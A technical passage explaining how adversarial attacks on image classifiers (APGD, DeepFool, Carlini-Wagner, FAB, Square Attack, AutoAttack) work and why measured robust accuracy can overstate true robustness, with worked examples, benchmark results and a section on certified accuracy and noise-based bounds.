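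Auto-PGD (APGD) addresses the step-size problem by adjusting the step during the run. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which is called momentum. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

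With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. On most of the other 11, a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein think these models' gradients are so misleading that very large steps help by making the search close to random sampling.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD use up a budget, whereas minimum-norm attacks look for the nearest error. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed a fast method of this kind. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, in which case the distance to the boundary with each other class k has a simple formula:

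distance to class k = |zₖ − z_y| / ‖∇zₖ − ∇z_y‖₂

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is how much that gap can shrink per unit of L2 distance. Take the photograph from earlier, with logits of 9 for "cat", 7 for "lynx" and 5 for "dog". Suppose the gap to "lynx" can shrink by 4 per unit and the gap to "dog" by 10. The boundary with "lynx" is then 2/4 = 0.5 away and the one with "dog" is 4/10 = 0.4 away, so "dog" is closer even though its logit is lower.

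DeepFool moves the image straight towards the nearest of these boundaries. Real boundaries are curved, so the image may still be on the correct side afterwards. If so, DeepFool recomputes the logits and gradients and moves the image again, stopping as soon as the predicted class changes, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes. It chooses the new class during the search, so the attack is untargeted. For a linear classifier, it finds the smallest perturbation that changes the class (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The perturbation it finds for a deep network gives an upper limit on the smallest size, since the linear approximation may miss a shorter path in another direction. Carlini and Wagner describe DeepFool as efficient, and its perturbations as smaller than those of the L-BFGS search that Szegedy and colleagues used.

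Carlini and Wagner spend far more computation to get closer to the minimum. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with all pixel values in [0, 1]

where f measures how far the image still is from the goal. They wrote it for a chosen class t:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, which they used for most attacks, f is the highest other logit minus the logit for t, until t's logit is at least as high and f becomes zero. Only the first term then remains, so the search reduces the size of the perturbation. With a larger κ, t's logit must exceed every other logit by a margin. To look for any error instead, an attacker can replace the gap with z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

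The constant c sets how heavily the objective weights missing the goal relative to distance. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance d, as for "lynx" above. The objective is d² + c(2 − 4d) until the gap closes at d = 0.5, and it is lowest at d = 2c if 2c is below 0.5. With c = 0.1, the search stops at a distance of 0.2, with more than half the gap still open and the prediction unchanged. With c at 0.25 or more, the search reaches the boundary.

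A larger c does no harm in this simple case, but in a deep network it can lead the search to an error that is farther away than necessary, because the first steps then follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

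This takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of different versions of f, they tried 20 values of c for each attack and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, 200,000 in all. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjust w instead. They also round the result to whole 8-bit levels before counting a success, since rounding can undo a perturbation as small as theirs.

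*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced a more recent minimum-norm attack, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundaries between classes as linear. It can minimize the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the perturbation, where L1 is the sum of all the absolute changes. Its untargeted form needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which is manageable for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Croce and Hein don't use FAB to test classifiers that add randomness to their predictions, because the images it produces lie on or just past a boundary, so a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo the error.

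### Which loss to climb

What an attacker wants to change is the prediction, but the prediction is a step function, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore climbs a smoother loss and hopes that the prediction changes on the way. For untargeted attacks there are three common choices:

- cross-entropy: −log p_y
- logit margin: maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y
- difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): (maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

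In the last formula, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and most early attacks climbed it. Its weakness shows in its gradient:

∇ₓ(−log p_y) = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇zᵢ

For the cat photograph, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.867, "lynx" 0.117 and "dog" 0.016, so the factors in front of the three logit gradients are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction the same but lowers the probability of "lynx" to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use. The computer stores it as zero and the probability of "cat" as exactly 1. Every factor is then zero, so the sign of the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

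One published CIFAR-10 defence classified 81.30% of ordinary test images correctly. APGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.67% when using cross-entropy, but to 41.16% when using a version of DLR. Nearly all the entries in the cross-entropy gradient were zero. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before attacking, ordinary PGD on cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's accuracy under attack.

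The same confident prediction does not stall a cross-entropy attack on a chosen class. The attack lowers −log pₜ, whose gradient is Σᵢ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇zₜ). When nearly all the probability is on "cat", this gradient is close to ∇z_cat − ∇zₜ, which has no vanishing factor. This failure therefore affects only the search for an arbitrary error, which is the easier of the two goals.

The logit margin avoids the problem by skipping the softmax. It is also easy to interpret because it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. However, it still grows with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. DLR divides the margin by another difference between logits, which cancels the scale. The margin in the example is 7 − 9 = −2 and becomes −200 when the logits grow a hundredfold, while DLR is −2/4 = −0.5 in both cases. DLR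 needs at least three classes because its formula uses the third-highest logit.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on the same 43 classifiers, with 100 iterations and five restarts. The average robust accuracies were as follows, and lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | PGD with momentum and a fixed step of ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
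| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step-size rule. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin lowered the average by more than four points, compared with no more than two points for switching from fixed steps to APGD. Some of these classifiers have the vanishing gradients just described, which widens the gap between the losses. On individual models the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR is the safer choice. The loss made little difference among models trained against L2 attacks.

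None of the three losses is best on every classifier. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) tested 25 defended classifiers. Cross-entropy was the strongest loss on some and trailed the margin by over four points on others. One reason may be that the margin involves only the true class and its current strongest rival, so a search can keep moving towards that rival until the budget runs out, even if another class was within reach. Cross-entropy gives at least some weight to every wrong class.

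They therefore changed the loss partway through a run, using cross-entropy for the first 50 iterations and another loss for the remaining 50. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy followed by the margin gave a robust accuracy 1.05 points lower on average than the better of those two losses alone. Cross-entropy followed by DLR gave one 1.39 points lower than the better of cross-entropy and DLR alone. The second improvement was larger because DLR alone did worse than the margin alone in this experiment, which left more room for improvement. The two combinations ended within 0.1 points of each other on every CIFAR-10 model.

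The average gains were 0.81 and 1.19 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, and 2.08 and 2.29 points on ImageNet. Combining the margin with DLR added almost no gain, presumably because the two losses are so similar. The benefit seems to come from switching between losses of different shapes, and Antoniou and colleagues observed that alternating runs visited points farther apart. All these runs started from the unaltered image, with fixed steps and no restarts, so stronger searches might gain less.

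### Searching without gradients

If a classifier's gradients are useless, an attacker can still try changes and observe their effect on the logits. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) do this by picking a square at a random position in the image at each step and changing the pixel values inside it by as much as the budget allows. The attack keeps the change only if the loss falls. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives this loss as the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, z_y − maxₖ≠y zₖ, so the attack has succeeded once the loss is negative.

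The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search makes coarse changes first and fine ones later. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) links their shape to the convolutional filters in image networks, which process small groups of neighbouring pixels. A compact square affects many of the same filters at once, while the effects of scattered random changes would tend to cancel.

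Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. It needs many queries, each of which runs the classifier on another altered image. On ImageNet, untargeted Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L∞ attack that used only scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that it sometimes beats white-box attacks.

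### AutoAttack

Each of these searches fails on some classifiers, and an evaluator usually can't tell in advance which. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for new defences, runs four of them with fixed settings, in this order:

| Part | Type | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | white-box, untargeted | climbs cross-entropy within the budget | 100 iterations |
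| APGD-T | white-box, targeted | climbs a targeted form of DLR within the budget | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes |
| FAB-T | white-box, targeted | looks for the smallest perturbation | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | black-box, untargeted | tries random squares within the budget | 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all of the wrong classes. The two targeted parts are used to find errors of any kind, and Croce and Hein chose them because they usually found more errors than their untargeted versions.

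The targeted form of DLR needs a different denominator:

(zₜ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

With the original denominator, the loss for changing the cat photograph's label to "dog" would be (5 − 9)/(9 − 5) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as "cat" had the highest logit and "dog" the third-highest, so the gradient would be zero and would give the attack no direction to follow. Using the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator restores a nonzero gradient, but the loss then needs at least four classes.

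An image counts as an error if at least one of the four attacks succeeds on it. FAB-T has no budget of its own, so it succeeds if it finds an error at a distance of at most ε. The released program first removes the images that the classifier already gets wrong, then runs each attack only on the images for which all earlier attacks have failed. The order therefore mainly affects the running time. Quick attacks run first and remove the easy images, and only an image on which every attack fails goes through all 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

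These are some of the robust accuracies Croce and Hein measured, in per cent, when they ran each part separately and then combined the results:

| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images (CIFAR-10) | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Training that controls the network's level sets (CIFAR-10) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
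| Jacobian regularisation, which shapes the gradients (CIFAR-10) | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all, which makes the output jump (CIFAR-10) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Adversarial training with PGD (MNIST) | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

The four parts gave roughly similar results on the first model. The second model is the defence whose cross-entropy gradients vanish. On the k-winners-take-all model, FAB-T found no errors, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, found the most. The other parts still found errors on almost two percentage points of images that Square Attack had missed. Square Attack was also the strongest single part on all nine MNIST models.

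APGD-T was the most dependable of the four attacks across the 49 classifiers in the study. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB-T up to 59.

On ordinary adversarially trained models, a search that takes much less computation finds almost as many errors as the full AutoAttack sequence. Antoniou and colleagues used the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses in turn within a single run of 100 iterations. On the five CIFAR-10 models that appear in both papers, this gave robust accuracies 0.3 to 1.0 points above AutoAttack's. That might be accurate enough for a quick check during development, though not for ranking closely matched models.

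## When does a measured error rate fall short of the true one?

An evaluator who ran only FAB-T on the k-winners-take-all classifier would have concluded that no perturbation within the budget could cause an error, but Square Attack found errors on most of the images.

A successful attack settles the matter for its image. Anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and check that the answer is wrong and that the perturbation is within the budget, and it makes no difference how the attacker found it. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Let the true error rate be the share of test images on which at least one perturbation within the budget causes an error, including the images that the classifier gets wrong without any change. Then

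measured error rate ≤ true error rate

and measured robust accuracy is never below true robust accuracy. Sampling error can push a rate in either direction, but a weak search can only make the error rate look too low.

The shortfall is often large. As Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than previously measured in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Talluri attributes the earlier overestimates to poorly tuned attacks and misleading gradients.

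### Too few steps or restarts

Each step and each restart gives an attack another chance to find an error, so an attack that stops early can miss some. Scionis and colleagues measured this on an ImageNet classifier by running a combination of minimum-norm attacks with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the classifier as one query. At an L1 budget of 40, robust accuracy was 35.2% with 4,000 queries, 32.9% with 8,000 and 32.0% with 12,000. The largest run used 8,000 more queries than the smallest, and all but 200 of these went to restarts from new random points. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, all three runs gave 54.1% for the same classifier, so the number of queries needed depends on the norm as well as the model.

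Evaluators often shorten attacks to save computing time. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on a fixed 25% of the test images, used 40 steps instead of the usual 100, and left out the FAB attack. Wang justifies the shorter runs by arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that more steps rarely help on the others. Wang estimates that the resulting robust accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

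That is accurate enough for a rough estimate, but some of the improvements Wang reports for a new defence are about as small. They range from 0.4 points on one CIFAR-100 model to 5.6 on one CIFAR-10 model. Wang argues that the shortcut does not affect these comparisons because every model went through the same test. But the bias cancels out only if the shortened search misses about as many errors on the new defence as on the old models, and the new defence is unusually hard to search, for reasons explained below. With 2,500 images, each rate also has a sampling error of up to about ±2 points.

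An evaluator might hope to tell from the run itself whether an attack has done its job. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on three versions of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Attacks with 20 steps and three restarts gave these results:

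| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then followed single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and presents the results for a budget of 0.1. The average loss on the two adversarially trained models ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness, because the two models' robust accuracies are almost 60 points apart at a budget of 0.2. But the loss curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising.

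The evidence on gradient directions is better. Durgule measured how well successive gradients lined up, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average at the first step was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, yet the two models are about equally robust at the budget of these attacks. Gradient alignment is therefore a poor guide to robustness, at least for this one small network.

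The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the three models most clearly. This measure partly overlaps with the robustness result, because images that never fail during a run count as robust in that run.

When the loss levelled off within 20 steps, Durgule also took this as a sign that the attack had run long enough. A level loss shows that the search has stopped making progress, but this also happens when the gradients provide no useful direction.

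### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead the attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. This happened with the CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradients vanish. Running APGD with that loss for more steps would have uncovered few of the errors that the rest of AutoAttack found.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 as a systematic failure of published defences and called it "obfuscated gradients". Talluri credits them with breaking seven defences that had appeared at a single conference that year. One of their remedies, which Wang also uses, is to run the real model forwards but replace any step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards.

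Masking can be unintentional. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found it in TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on the adversarial part of the loss. Guo and colleagues described a related problem, in which one term of the attacker's loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the search. Their attack, which handles the terms separately, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack can therefore be higher than the true value, even when it is already low.

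One warning sign that a measured error rate is too low is that a black-box attack finds more errors than white-box attacks on the same model. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients, which should help but evidently did not on the k-winners-take-all model.

Talluri's testing program screens models for masking before it runs any compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that masking was present in 92% of the configurations the program flagged. That figure measures how often a flag is correct, but an evaluator worried about inflated accuracy also needs to know how many masked models the program fails to flag.

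### Randomised defences

Some defences add randomness, so the classifier can give the same image different labels on different runs. In diffusion purification, for example, a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes the noise before classification, which is meant to remove any perturbation too.

Suppose a randomised defence misclassifies a certain altered image 30% of the time. A test with a single run has a 70% chance of recording the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of getting at least one wrong answer. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over many runs, it will almost always classify this image correctly, and the attacker has to find a perturbation that works more often. The "true" error rate therefore depends on whether the evaluator measures the chance of at least one error in many attempts,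 the average error rate or the error rate of the majority vote.

The attacker also needs a gradient through the whole random procedure. Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests of diffusion purification had computed this gradient incorrectly and drawn too few random samples. When they corrected both mistakes, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that used a majority vote. Talluri, who summarises their work, reports that a second group independently confirmed the finding with its own testing framework, and suggests at least 50 random draws as a standard. When the error probability for an image is near one half, 50 draws estimate it to within about 14 percentage points, so the outcome of a majority vote remains uncertain on borderline images.

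### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every model. A defence may stop all four and still be easy to break for someone who knows how it works. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator studies the defence and then designs an attack against it.

Wang's defence shows why this can be necessary. It starts with an ordinary classifier, in which a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into logits. The defence then adds a second stage:

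1. The ordinary classifier assigns every image in a batch to a class.
2. The defence averages the features of the images in each class.
3. It blends these averages with longer-running averages from the training data.
4. Each image gets the class whose blended average is nearest to its own features.

The first step assigns classes with argmax, which creates two problems for an attacker. First, argmax has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the gradient of the softmax probabilities, which doesn't match what the defence computes. Second, a tiny change to an image can switch its assigned class and abruptly shift the averages, so a gradient from one step of the attack may be wrong by the next.

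Wang instead computed perturbations on two simpler models and tested them on the real defence. One model was the ordinary classifier alone, and the other was a smooth version of the defence with softmax probabilities in place of the argmax. Because Square Attack needs no gradients, Wang also ran it directly on the defence.

These attacks revealed that an early version of the defence, which used only the averages from the current batch, was weak. Its apparent robustness came from the argmax, and perturbations computed on the ordinary classifier defeated it. The final version did better in Wang's test on the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, raising robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% while lowering clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. But Wang designed both the defence and the attack, and earlier defences have been broken, so there is reason to wait until outsiders have tried to break this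 one.

### AttackBench

Evaluators also need to know how far each attack usually falls short. Nobody knows the smallest perturbation that would fool a large network on a given image, so researchers compare each attack with the best result from many attacks.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) recombined components of several well-known attacks, such as the loss, the random start and the optimiser, into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. At each budget, they found the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks reached and ranked the attacks by how close they came to it. The ranking depended heavily on the dataset, whether the model had adversarial training, and how they measured the attacker's effort.

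*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) combines attacks image by image, which gives a tighter limit than taking the best single attack at each perturbation budget. It compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, from six public software libraries and the attacks' original developers, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes, and had its default settings wherever possible. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation found within those queries, whereas many attack programs return only the last one they tried. For attacks that need a fixed budget, it searches for the smallest budget that works.

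The score compares areas under the robust accuracy curve. Let A be clean accuracy, and let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified. With both areas measured from 0 to ε₀, an attack's optimality on one model is

(A × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A × ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly. One attack fools it with perturbations of 2, 6 and 9 levels, and another with 4, 5 and 7. Taking the smaller perturbation for each image gives best distances of 2, 5 and 7, and ε₀ is the largest of these, 7. The area under each curve is the average distance, counting anything above 7 as 7. This is 5 for the first attack, 5.33 for the second and 4.67 for the combination. The first attack therefore scores (7 − 5)/(7 − 4.67) = 86%, and the second scores 71%. An attack's global optimality is its average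 score over several models, and this determines its rank.

These attacks came first for each norm. L0 is the number of values the attacker changes.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Score | First on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | DDN | at least 98.1% |
| L∞ | APGD, targeted version | 97.6% | APGD, targeted version | 99.2% |

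Older and faster methods did much worse on CIFAR-10. FGSM scored 62.9% under L∞, even with a search for the smallest budget that worked, and one implementation of DeepFool scored 46.8%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that nearly all the leading attacks set step length independently of gradient size, and that none of the winners kept a fixed step size. This agrees with Croce and Hein's diagnosis of PGD. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

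An attack's implementation can matter as much as its method. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation but only about 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in ART. The extra starts used up the queries before the search could try smaller budgets. ART's version is therefore a poor choice when queries are limited, though the extra starts might help with a larger query allowance.

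An attack's original implementation sometimes does worse than another version. On ImageNet under L∞, the original APGD scored 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy loss while AdvLib used DLR, which may explain the gap, but Cinà and colleagues do not report a test that changed only the loss.

Some attack programs have bugs. The original version of the BB attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can stop with a class label error, and an L0 attack in Foolbox can crash while bringing a perturbation back within its limit.

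Running an attack with no limit on perturbation size is a simple way to check for faults that don't cause a crash. The attack can then replace the image altogether, so a sound search should always find an error. Foolbox's version of BB found one for only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images under L2. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise practitioners to inspect an attack's implementation before relying on its results.

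### Choosing a combination of attacks

AttackBench ranks attacks individually, but the second-best attack adds little if it fails on the same images as the best. Scionis and colleagues therefore used AttackBench's score to choose combinations of attacks. They chose from seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that they adapted to look for the smallest perturbation, and allowed restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. Their program starts with no queries assigned to any attack, then repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would improve the combined score most per added query, until no queries are left.

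They built the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks was not specific to the models used to make it. On the 13 new models, the results were:

| Norm | Mean score, 4,000 queries | Mean score, 12,000 queries | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack, 12,000 queries | Models where it matched or beat AutoAttack |
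|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

The last two columns are for the standard budgets. AutoAttack is itself a combination of attacks, so the gain over any one of its parts would be at least as large. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet classifier trained against L∞ attacks. At an L2 budget of 3, its robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. AutoAttack had therefore missed errors on at least 48 of the 1,000 test images.

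Under L∞, by contrast, the new combination was slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the standard budget, even with more queries than AutoAttack used on any of these models. Scionis and colleagues suggest that attacks for this norm are close to their limit because researchers have used it more than any other. This offers some reassurance about L∞ figures for adversarially trained models, but little about models with masked gradients, since every attack in the pool is white-box and follows gradients. Evaluators still need an attack like Square Attack for those models.

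The combinations are nested, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and add more later. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to reject weak defences early. In their example, one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below another's after 12,000. More queries can only lower the first curve, so they reject that model without running the remaining 8,000.

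This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the second model is more robust. Its curve is also only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a stronger attack might bring it below the first model's curve. Proving the ranking would require a lower limit on the second model's robust accuracy, which no attack can provide.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy supplies this lower limit. It is the share of test images for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct prediction. For the same model, images, norm and budget,

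certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

For a linear classifier the proof takes one line. In the earlier example of telling 3s from 7s, the score was 0.2 and the weights were 3, −2, 1 and −1. An L∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most ε × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 7ε. At a budget of 7/255 the score cannot fall below about 0.2 − 0.192 = 0.008, so the answer cannot change and the image has a certificate. At 8/255 the score can fall to about −0.02, and FGSM finds a perturbation that lowers it that far. The proof and the attack agree here because both compute the worst case exactly.

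A deep network has no such simple formula. For every image, an exact verification method would either find an error or prove that none exists, so the two limits would be equal. A proof that relies on a cautious estimate of the worst case can fail even when the image is safe. Neither a missing certificate nor a failed attack shows whether an error exists.

Suppose an evaluator certifies 380 of 1,000 images, and an attack leaves 520 correctly classified. True robust accuracy on these images is then between 38% and 52%, because 140 of the 520 have neither a proof of robustness nor a known error. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound and a tighter proof could raise the lower bound, but the gap alone does not show whether the attack or the proof is too weak. One model is provably more robust than another on these images if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's robust accuracy under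 attack.

A certificate covers only the norm and budget in its proof. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing randomised smoothing, which certifies robustness under L2. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for an L2 budget of 0.5 would not cover every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

The programs that produce the proofs can also contain mistakes. Talluri cites He and colleagues, who found bugs in three established verifiers using a test suite called SoundnessBench. If an attack succeeds on an image that has a certificate for the same norm and budget, either the proof or the program that checked it is wrong.

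## How often do small perturbations cause errors in current classifiers?

Random noise gives a baseline for these rates. A classifier that misclassifies even a few noisy copies of an image probably also misclassifies some image much closer to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated how much closer in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

### From noise to the nearest error

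Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a correctly classified image, and the noise never changes the true class. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes, and lies at an L2 distance d from the image.

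Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixel values the image has. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d, so

μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ), which gives d = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

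With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is usually much longer than this. Its typical length is σ√n for an image with n values, or 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. A random perturbation of length 5.54 causes an error only 1% of the time, while a perturbation of length 0.23 in the right direction always reaches the boundary. This contrast comes from the number of values in the image. With only three values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. The contrast also fits Szegedy and colleagues' results with random noise.

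The boundary moves away only slowly as noise errors become rarer. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error is still only about 0.48 away, just inside the standard L2 budget of 0.5. The L∞ distance is also small. If the weights that define the boundary are roughly normally distributed, an attacker can cross a boundary at an L2 distance of 0.23 by changing each pixel value by about 1.3 levels out of 255.

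Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on them. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ and the distance to that error roughly fit the formula. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance, so the real deviation may be smaller.

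The prediction can be far off for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error labelled "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The noise errors for one class do not show how close the other classes are.

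The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume flatness. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the region where the classifier errs. This guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not the original image, so it complements the measurements above but cannot replace them.

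A flat boundary is the best case under this theorem because it puts the errors as far from the noisy copies as possible. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to that limit. Such a network can move errors farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did reduce errors under noise. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier was an exception, since it resisted small perturbations better without making fewer errors under noise.

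Testing with noise can also help expose weak defences. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, appeared to work only because they gave attacks misleading gradients. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test is quick and needs no gradients, but the MNIST exception shows that an effective defence can also fail it.

### Ordinarily trained classifiers

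If changing pixel values by only a level or two can cause errors, changes of up to eight levels should fool an ordinary classifier on almost any image. RobustBench includes one undefended CIFAR-10 model for reference, a convolutional network called WideResNet-28-10. It classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% after AutoAttack at 8/255.

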